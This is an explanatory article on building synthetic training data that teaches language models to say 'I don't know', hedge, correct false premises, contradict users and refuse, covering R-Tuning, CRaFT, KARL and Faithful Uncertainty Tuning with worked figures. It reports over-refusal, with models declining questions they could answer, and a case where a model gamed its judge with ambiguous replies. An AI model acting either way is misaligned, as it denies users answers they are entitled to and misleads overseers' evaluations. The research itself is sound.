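# Synthetic training data that teaches language models to doubt, disagree and refuse

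## What does a training example of doubt, disagreement or refusal look like?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model generates for use in training a model. Developers can use it to teach an AI assistant when not to give the answer a user asked for. The assistant may need to say that it is unsure or does not know, point out a mistake in the question, disagree with the user, or refuse the request. Developers teach all of these behaviours largely by example. The examples share one format but differ in the fact that makes the response correct.

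A large language model uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one and repeats the step. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model holds plenty of information but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into an assistant.

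### Instruction datasets

Post-training usually begins with an instruction dataset, a collection of prompts paired with the responses the model should give. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) divide each record into three parts: a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the input messages (the conversation so far) and the output message. They count a record as a refusal if the output declines all or part of the instruction. They argue that such records strongly affect both a model's safety and how often it makes things up. But outsiders know little about what the commercial datasets contain, because companies rarely publish them.

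People once had to write the responses because no model wrote well enough. Models now write a large share of them, and in Lambert's judgement synthetic data has "largely won" for this kind of training. Except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, a strong model produces better responses at scale than most human writers can. Datasets have grown accordingly, from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 2023 to about 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3, from 2025. Judging which response is better also costs less with a model, at under a cent per judgement compared with a dollar or more for a person.

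The saving can come with more bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while synthetic preference data is consistent but biased. If a teacher model (the model whose outputs serve as training data) declines too readily, it will do so across thousands of records.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on these prompt-response pairs. The trainer joins each prompt *x* and response *y* into one sequence, with markers that show where the user's part ends and the assistant's begins, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce a loss:

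$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>) is the probability that the model gives to the response's *t*-th token, given the prompt and the response's earlier tokens. In practice, trainers average the sum over tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

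The loss covers only the response, because trainers mask the prompt so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes this convention as a weight of zero on prompt tokens and one on response tokens. It argues for other weights, partly because full weight on responses can make a model overfit to common response patterns. This is a real risk for refusals, since a dataset may pair thousands of different prompts with the same sentence.

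The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the written response after that prompt. It doesn't measure whether the response is true or whether the model could have answered the question. If the written response is "I don't know", training makes those words more likely even when the model knows the answer. The model may learn to be honest about what it doesn't know or merely form a habit of declining, depending on which prompts the developer pairs with those words.

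### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

A preference pair adds something that a single response cannot carry, namely an example of what the model should not have done. It consists of one prompt *x*, a chosen response y<sub>c</sub> and a rejected response y<sub>r</sub>. The most common way to train on such pairs without a separate scoring model is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

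$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Δ(y) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a response y has become since then. The loss compares this change for the chosen response with the change for the rejected one. σ maps the scaled difference to a number between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. At the start of training, both changes are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as Δ for the chosen response rises relative to Δ for the rejected one.

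Because only the gap between the two responses counts, DPO can lower the probability of both, as Lambert explains, provided that the rejected one falls further. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran into a related problem in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* After DPO alone, their model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence they wanted, so they added the SFT loss on the chosen responses. For questions the model can answer, their pairs use the correct answer as the chosen response and "I don't know" as the rejected one. For questions it can't answer, "I don't know" is chosen and the model's own wrong answer is rejected. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the first kind of pair for questions about images, expressly to keep the model from becoming too cautious.

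In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a common scheme for factual questions that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

### Five records and what makes them right

The records in this table are invented, one for each behaviour.

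| Behaviour | Prompt | Response to learn | What makes it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | In what year was the Battle of Manzikert? | Probably 1071. I would put my confidence at about 70%. | The model's own knowledge |
| Abstention | Who wrote the music for the 1934 documentary *Song of Ceylon*? | I don't know who wrote it. The film's credits would tell you. | The model's own knowledge |
| Correcting a false premise | Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | He didn't. The prize cited his work on the photoelectric effect. | The state of the world |
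| Contradicting a user | I worked out that 17 × 6 is 112. Please confirm. | It is 102. 17 × 5 is 85, and another 17 makes 102. | The user's error |
| Safety refusal | Write a text that looks as if it came from my neighbour's bank, so I can get her password. | I won't write that, because it would help steal her login. I can explain how to spot such messages. | A policy |

Walter Leigh composed the music for *Song of Ceylon*. A model that reliably recalls this should say so, and for that model the abstention record is a bad example. Similarly, the 70% in the hedging record is right only if the model is correct about seven times in ten when it states that figure. Developers therefore test the model before they label the question. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), for instance, defines a known question as one that the model answers correctly before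 the new training, and an unknown question as one that it answers incorrectly.

Developers therefore cannot simply copy such labels from a dataset made for another model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on "I don't know" labels derived from its own answers, it answered 28.57% of the test questions correctly. That figure fell to 18.35% with labels derived from a Mistral model and 8.85% with labels from a Baichuan model. The share of questions that Llama declined although it knew the answer rose from 19.24% with its own labels to 27.68% with Mistral's and 36.37% with Baichuan's. The borrowed datasets also contained a great many "I don't know" labels, which probably caused part of the damage, but the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the mismatch between the labels and what Llama knew.

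The Einstein record, by contrast, is right for every model, and a developer can reuse it freely. But the trained model will later meet premises that it cannot check. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models about features that the video game *Minecraft* had added after the models' sources ended. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0 points. The item exists and gives 4. The reply looks much like the Einstein correction, but the paper calls it premise denial and does not count it as an abstention, because the model had no grounds for its claim.

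In the multiplication record, the right answer depends only on the arithmetic, whatever the user thinks. The model has to learn to keep to that answer when someone wants a different one. The opposite habit, agreeing with people even when that makes the answer less accurate, is called sycophancy. Since the input can hold a whole conversation, such a record may also start with a correct answer from the assistant, continue with the user's objection, and train the model only on its reply to the objection.

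The bank message is different again, because the model is able to write it. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish refusals where the model *cannot* comply from refusals where it *should not*, and note that the second judgement varies with culture, law and personal outlook. Somebody has to decide on a policy before anyone can label the record, and a developer who reuses another company's refusals also adopts that company's policy.

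Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge and harmful requests as three separate grounds for abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) leaves safety aside but otherwise defines abstention broadly, as any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty or points out a false premise. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram and the user has not given the dog's weight. No model could answer that, so here the label does carry over from one model to another.

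### Measuring the result

Four measures recur in this field. An LLM judge, a language model that labels the responses, usually does the counting.

*Abstention recall* measures how often a model abstains when it should, and *abstention precision* measures how often its abstentions are appropriate. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, reasoning that the models they tested had high precision anyway. Their judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

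*Accuracy on attempted questions* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions that the model tried to answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual recall, calls it "correct given attempted". Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, show how far it can diverge from plain accuracy. On questions that models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and GPT-5 got 55.7%. But GPT-5 left 13.3% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 1.9%, so on attempted questions GPT-5 came out ahead, by 64.3% to 58.2%. (Their name for the unanswered share is "hedging rate", although it measures abstention.)

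*Compliance with harmful requests* is the share of harmful prompts to which the model gives an unsafe response, and the *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it declines. A model can over-refuse because it has learned to associate refusing with innocent wording in its harmful training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such wording refusal triggers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). A sample of 21 models is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but the results do show that one model can have lower rates of both errors than another. On one set of prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B declined 0.80% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, declined 40.70% and complied with 11.70%.

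None of these figures is enough on its own, as this example shows. Suppose a test has 100 questions that the model should be able to answer and 100 that nobody could. One model declines all 200. Another answers all 200 and gets 70 of the answerable ones right. A third, selective model declines 80 of the unanswerable questions and 15 of the answerable ones, and gets 65 of the remaining 85 answerable questions right.

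| | Declines everything | Answers everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Abstention precision | 50% | undefined | 84% (80 of 95) |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | undefined | 35% (70 of 200) | 62% (65 of 105) |
| Answerable questions declined | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 0% | 70% | 65% |

A model that declines everything has perfect abstention recall but is useless. If it answered one question correctly and declined the rest, its accuracy on attempted questions would also be perfect. In a safety test, a model that declines everything would comply with no harmful requests but have an over-refusal rate of 100%.

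Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it used to answer correctly. Gao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on a set of factual questions, with a prompt that allowed it to abstain. It answered 23.0% correctly, declined 32.5% and got 44.5% wrong. They then applied R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on "I don't know" labels for questions it seems unsure of. Wrong answers fell to 3.3%, but the model declined 87.4% of the questions and answered only 9.3% correctly, less than half the earlier share.

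## How is data made that teaches a model to say "I don't know"?

Because "I don't know" labels have to match what a particular model doesn't know, developers usually test the model on questions with known answers and write "I don't know", or something similar, as the response to those it gets wrong. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) set this pattern. Later developers have mostly changed how they test the model, which questions they keep, or when they count a question as too hard.

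### R-Tuning

The pretrained model answers each question in the dataset once. If its answer matches the correct answer, the question goes into a "certain" set; if not, it goes into an "uncertain" set. The developer builds a training record from the question, the correct answer and a fixed follow-up question, which asks whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its own knowledge. The record ends with "I am sure" for questions in the certain set and "I am unsure" for the others. The developer then trains the model on these records with ordinary SFT, computing the loss on the answer and the closing phrase.

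If a model is asked where the French architect Hippolyte Le Bas died and answers Lyon, its training record gives the correct answer, Paris, followed by "I am unsure". The phrase marks the question as one the model got wrong, even though the answer in the record is right. Over thousands of records, the model can learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

After training, the model answers a new question. The software then adds the follow-up and measures the probability the model assigns to "sure" and "unsure". Zhang and colleagues combined this with the probability of the answer itself into one confidence score. Because the model always produces an answer, the developer has to choose a score below which users see "I don't know" instead. The labels have only two levels, whereas Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a later method, trains a model to match its wording to degrees of uncertainty.

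### Replacing the answer

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the correct answers in the uncertain records with expressions of ignorance. A model trained this way declines without a second step. But the developer loses those correct answers as training data, can't see what the model would have answered, and can't make it answer more often without retraining. Later comparisons often use this version under the name R-Tuning, and Gao and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B.

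On ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, LLaMA-7B answered 63.72% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, which taught it to attempt every question. After training on replaced answers, it attempted 44.11% of the questions and got 85.95% of those right. Its answers were far more reliable, but it answered only about 38% of all the questions correctly. A smaller model, OpenLLaMA-3B, did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It attempted 5.79% of the questions and got 21.99% of those right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had scored 21.22% before training, so most of the questions counted as known were probably lucky guesses.

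The wording of the replacement also matters. The experiment used 16 stock phrases from earlier work, many of which describe what anyone knows, not just the model, such as "It is impossible to know" and "There is much debate". The trained model falsely replied that it was impossible to know where Le Bas died and that the birthplace of Miami native Blaine Willenborg was not known. "I don't know" would have been true in both cases.

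As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model towards either the correct answer or "unknown" for each question, whichever the model already gave a higher probability. On ParaRel questions from unfamiliar domains, the share that LLaMA-7B attempted rose from 28.07% to 49.15%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 69.54% to 55.52%.

### Labels without an answer key

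A variant of R-Tuning sorts the questions by how much the model's answers vary. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the developer computes the entropy of the answers:

$$u = -\sum_{j} p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

Here p(a<sub>j</sub> | q) is the share of the ten answers to question q that give the answer a<sub>j</sub>. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, says Canberra nine times and Sydney once. Asked for Willenborg's birthplace, it says New York four times, Chicago three times, Miami twice and Boston once. Then

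$$u_{\text{capital}} = -(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

$$u_{\text{birthplace}} = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

Ten identical answers would give a u of 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, about 2.30. The developer ranks all the questions by u, then appends "I am unsure" to the most uncertain half and "I am sure" to the rest.

This method requires no answer key for deciding which questions the model knows, although the records still contain the correct answers. But entropy measures only consistency, so if a model wrongly answers Sydney ten times out of ten, it scores 0 and the question lands in the "sure" half. The cut at one half is also arbitrary, since half the questions are labeled "unsure" whether the dataset is easy or hard.

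### What R-Tuning achieved

Zhang and colleagues scored the appended versions by average precision, which measures whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident, calculates the share of answers that are correct up to and including each correct answer, and averages these shares. If a model gives three correct answers and one wrong one, it scores 100% when the wrong answer ranks last and about 64% when it ranks first.

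R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons, which covered ParaRel and MMLU, three model sizes, and both familiar and unfamiliar domains. Six of the ten gains were under one point. The three large gains, of 10 to 17 points, all came from LLaMA-13B, and in two of those cases ordinary fine-tuning gave the 13B model a lower score than the 7B model. One of the two losses was on ParaRel questions from unfamiliar domains, where LLaMA-7B scored 74.61% with R-Tuning and 78.08% with ordinary fine-tuning. There, the ordinary model's answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the trained expressions of doubt did. Labels based on entropy raised the R-Tuning score to 76.44%, still below ordinary fine-tuning. Entropy labels beat labels based on correctness in all six ParaRel comparisons, but in only two of six on MMLU.

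When LLaMA-7B was trained on five datasets at once, R-Tuning barely changed its average score (69.11% with R-Tuning, 68.94% without), but scores on individual datasets changed much more. R-Tuning raised the score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, from 41.92% to 57.57%. It lowered the score on MMLU from 63.88% to 54.19%.

### Llama 3's knowledge probe

Meta used a similar test to train Llama 3, its family of open models from 2024, but had the model generate the questions too. The procedure has six steps:

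1. Take a snippet of text from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the snippet.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the snippet as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to serve as the training response.

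This requires no ready-made question set, since any factual passage will do. The questions also concern text the model has already seen, which fits Meta's principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add new facts. The informativeness test presumably excludes vague replies, which contain no confident error to correct.

The same model writes the question, answers it and grades the answer, so a misunderstanding at one step may go unnoticed at the next. The snippet may also be wrong, so Meta added a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

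### How often must a model be right?

One answer is a noisy test, because a model may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Many later methods therefore sample several answers and compare the share that is correct with a threshold. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, sample ten answers to each open-ended question. If the correct share is below the threshold, they replace the answer in the training record with "I don't know". Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, sample 256 answers in their own version of R-Tuning and label a question unknown only if all are wrong.

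The rule greatly affects the chance that a question receives the label "I don't know". The table gives this chance for questions that a model gets right 1%, 30% or 70% of the time, assuming that the samples are independent.

| Rule for "I don't know" | Right 1% of the time | Right 30% | Right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, and it is wrong | 99% | 70% | 30% |
| Ten answers, fewer than five correct | nearly 100% | 85% | 5% |
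| 256 answers, none correct | 8% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

Which rule is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-c) = p - c(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means

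$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Pan and colleagues derive that, with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess. A model that is 60% likely to be right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points from answering if the penalty is 1, but 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points if the penalty is 3.

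By the same formula, a developer who labels with a threshold of τ is in effect deducting τ/(1 − τ) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of one half, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, while the rule with 256 samples suits a developer who considers errors almost harmless. So the knowledge boundary in the training data depends partly on the model and partly on a judgement about how bad errors are. A quiz app and a medical assistant could reasonably use different labels for the same model. If "I don't know" has replaced the answers, a developer who changes this judgement has to relabel the data and train again. With R-Tuning's appended phrase, the developer only has to move the cut-off on the confidence score.

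### Why these labels cause over-refusal

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with labels derived from its own answers, but the training still cut its correct answers from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. A strict threshold can explain part of such a drop, because it labels as unknown many questions that the model usually gets right. Zhu and colleagues propose two further causes.

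Zhu and colleagues describe one problem, which they call static conflict, in which similar questions receive opposite labels. In their example, a model is asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport. It correctly answers Chicago, so the training record keeps that answer. Asked the same about Chicago Rockford International Airport, it again answers Chicago. The correct answer is Rockford, so the record says "I don't know" instead. The model's internal representations of the two questions are close together, so training it to decline the Rockford question can also make it decline the O'Hare question.

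Researchers measured the overlap between the two kinds of examples by computing the share of "I don't know" examples that have a very similar neighbour among the examples with answers. The overlap was considerable in both models they tested. It shrank when they kept only the model's confident correct answers and hesitant wrong ones.

Dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, but the labels stay the same. In one example, the question is how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The model first answers 1, which is wrong, so the record gets the label "I don't know". Partway through training, the model would answer 3, which is correct, but the record still trains it to decline.

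Zhu and colleagues looked for such shifts by briefly fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on questions it already knew well and then retesting it. Scores rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where the model had started below 0.5. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the MMLU score is the probability the model gives to the correct letter, and any rise counts as an improvement, even from 0.10 to 0.11. On TriviaQA, where the score is the share of ten sampled answers that are correct, only 12% to 23% of the low-scoring questions improved, depending on the amount of training. Dynamic conflict may therefore matter much less for open-ended questions than for multiple-choice ones.

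### Keeping the clearer examples

If contradictory labels cause the damage, a developer can leave out the questions most likely to carry them. In CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues built for this purpose, the developer measures how often the model is right on each question and how certain it is, runs the brief fine-tuning described above, and measures again. The developer then drops the questions that the model mostly gets wrong but has started to improve on. From the remaining questions, the developer keeps the wrong answers where the model was least certain, relabeling them "I don't know", and the correct answers where it was most certain.

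CRaFT therefore discards many confident errors, the mistakes most likely to mislead a user. Llama 3's probe is designed to find answers that are informative and consistently wrong, so the two methods would treat a question differently if a model gave the same false answer to it every time.

The table shows what CRaFT did to Llama-3-8B on MMLU, compared with labels based on correctness alone.

| Llama-3-8B on MMLU | Correct | Wrong | Declined or unclear |
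|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| Correctness labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

In this MMLU test, CRaFT cut wrong answers by more than half but also lowered correct answers by 10.6 points, even though it is meant to reduce over-refusal. Each of its two filters, used alone, also lowered both. Across two models and four datasets, CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than plain correctness labels in seven of eight comparisons, and fewer wrong answers in seven of eight. These results suggest that CRaFT mainly makes models more cautious, and that its refusals are better targeted at questions the models would get wrong.

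Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that CRaFT clearly beats the simpler labels, 34.0 to 20.4, on a combined score they devised. The score subtracts the share of wrong answers, multiplied by a penalty, from the share of correct ones. The penalty is the ratio of correct to wrong answers before training, which is about 2 for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, so each error cancels about two correct answers. With a penalty of 1, CRaFT's lead shrinks to 43.7 against 42.3, and with a penalty below about 0.88, the simpler labels score higher.

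An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, find the unclear examples by looking inside the model. They first have it answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and mark the answers. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state at the end of a question whether it will answer correctly. The probe amounts to a flat boundary between "known" and "unknown" in the space of internal states. For a new question with internal state **x**, the distance from this boundary is

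$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

where **w** and b are the numbers that the probe has learned. The questions near the boundary form the "gray zone", in which the probe does little better than chance. An and colleagues keep only the 25% of questions farthest from it. Those on the known side keep their correct answers, and those on the unknown side get "I don't know".

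The main score, out of 100, combines how well the model answers questions it knew before training with how well it declines the others. On TriviaQA, filtering raised Llama-3-8B's score from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1, and Qwen3-8B's from 75.0 to 77.6. On Natural Questions, the gains were 5.3 and 2.9 points. An experiment with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA supports the explanation. Training on the farthest quarter of the questions gave 77.6, a middle quarter 74.6 and the nearest quarter 73.2. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% left too little data and gave 68.1.

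But a developer can get most of this benefit without a probe. An and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. This method scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, compared with 77.6 for the probe. A second version of the probe, which reads the model's internal state after it has answered, scored 75.6. Leaving out borderline questions seems to matter more than how the developer finds them.

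The mix of examples also matters. In a training set fixed at 20,000 examples, a larger share of questions with answers led to more correct answers but also more wrong ones. An and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning cannot remove over-abstention and false answers at the same time. The mix is also relevant to the CRaFT results, because Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answer whenever they trained a model to decline.

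### Replacing fixed labels with rewards

Gao and colleagues argue that better filtering cannot fix the basic problem, which is that labels made before training go out of date as the model learns. They also suspect that SFT teaches a model to memorise patterns of refusal instead of learning the limits of its knowledge. With reinforcement learning, the developer can test the model continually and reward whatever response is appropriate at the time.

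The common reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can teach a model to decline before it has learned to answer. Training reinforces a response if its reward is above the average for its group, meaning all the responses that the model wrote to the same question. If six of eight responses are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstentions. Groups that mix wrong answers with abstentions are very common early in training. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B soon declined every question. All the responses in a group then received the same reward, so training had nothing left to reinforce.

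Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, uses the eight responses to estimate whether the model can answer the question. If at least one is correct, a correct answer earns +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the first stage of training, this rule applies to half of the data. On the other half, only correct answers earn a reward, which encourages the model to keep trying to answer. In the second stage, the rule applies to all the data, so that the model learns to abstain on questions it still gets wrong.

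The table shows results on Natural Questions. The last column is the net score when a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds.

| Model and training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward of +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
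| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.3% | 87.4% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward of +1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

On Llama, KARL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning, so it does better however heavily errors are penalized. Compared with prompting alone, it cut wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points and raised correct answers by 4 points. But when Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the same model never abstained, and got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. KARL gave 13.6 points fewer correct answers than that and 27 points fewer wrong ones.

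For Qwen, the ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. KARL gave far more correct answers than the two alternatives, but also far more wrong ones. It beats both only if the penalty is less than about three quarters of the reward for a correct answer. KARL may make the model answer more often because training punishes abstaining whenever at least one of eight responses is correct. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance of that happening. By the formula above, a model facing a penalty of 1 should decline such a question, unless training makes it much better at answering it.

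The number of responses per question in effect sets the threshold for treating a question as impossible. With four responses instead of eight, KARL more often misclassified difficult questions as impossible, and Llama declined 56.8% of the questions and answered 32.2% correctly.

Pan and colleagues keep the simpler reward but adjust the incentive to abstain according to the question's difficulty. They compute *p*, the share of attempted answers that are correct, and add 1 − 2*p* to the training signal for each abstention. Abstaining gets a bonus of 0.5 if a quarter of the attempts are correct, and a penalty of 0.5 if three quarters are. The adjustment changes sign at *p* = 0.5, the same break-even point as before, so it mainly strengthens the training signal on either side. In a single training run, it beat the unadjusted reward on 17 of 31 test datasets, which is too narrow a margin to show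 much.

Reinforcement learning still needs an answer key and a way to grade every response. Gao and colleagues used a larger Llama model to judge whether answers were correct, but detected abstentions by searching for set phrases. When the judge also had to detect abstentions, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as uncertain otherwise.

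The choice of questions matters as much as it does for SFT. Gao and colleagues repeated the KARL training with questions that Llama got right about 90% of the time. Almost every group of eight answers contained a correct one, so the model almost never earned a reward for abstaining. On the test questions, it declined to answer 0.5% and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions that Llama got right only about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as the standard mix, with 43.0% of test questions answered correctly and 18.4% answered wrongly.

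## How is data made that teaches a model to hedge in proportion to its uncertainty?

A model that answers "I don't know" withholds its best guess, even when that guess is probably right. A hedged answer includes the guess and indicates how far to trust it. To write training examples of hedged answers, a developer has to measure the model's uncertainty about each answer and choose a phrase that matches it.

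### Calibration and faithfulness

A hedge is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. Of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. A hedge is *faithful* if it matches how consistent the model's own answers are. When the model gives an answer with 70% confidence, about 70% of its other attempts at the same question should agree with it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, it gives the same answer on every attempt, and 40 of those answers are right. On the other 50, only 40% of its attempts match its final answer, and 20 of those final answers are right. The table compares three ways of stating its confidence.

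| Stated confidence | Average gap from share correct | Average gap from agreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 points | 30 points | 0.50 |
| 100% on consistent answers, 40% on the rest | 10 points | 0 points | 0.71 |
| 80% on consistent answers, 40% on the rest | 0 points | 10 points | 0.71 |

AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the top row the hedge is calibrated, since 60 of the 100 answers are right, but it doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar case to show that calibration alone is too weak a goal. In the middle row the hedges are perfectly faithful, yet one in five of the answers the model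 presents as certain is wrong.

Faithfulness requires only the model and some questions, while calibration also requires an answer key, so Yona and colleagues consider faithfulness the more achievable target. However, a faithful model states its consistent mistakes with full confidence, so one that always names Sydney as Australia's capital would say that the capital is certainly Sydney.

Faithfulness also depends on how the developer measures the model's confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three measures to the same written reasoning from seven models and got different results. They suggest that a model may not have one underlying level of uncertainty for its words to match.

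### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, make training data out of the model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), has five steps before the fine-tuning itself:

1. Sample ten responses to a question, following the model's own probabilities.
2. Split each response into separate claims.
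3. For each claim, count how many of the other nine responses contradict it. If *k* of them do, the model's confidence in the claim is 1 − *k*/9.
4. Look up the phrase for that confidence and add it to the claim.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new response.

In practice they skipped the second step, because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim. The phrases come from this table, which draws on studies of how people interpret such words.

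| Confidence | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible |
| 10–20% | almost impossible |
| 20–30% | unlikely |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | possible |
| 55–70% | likely |
| 70–80% | quite likely |
| 80–90% | very likely |
| 90–100% | certain |

When the model was asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, it answered New York four times, Chicago three times, Miami twice and Boston once. Each New York answer agrees with three of the other nine answers, so its confidence is 33% and FUT would produce "It is somewhat doubtful that Willenborg was born in New York." Chicago would get "unlikely", Miami "almost impossible" and Boston "impossible".

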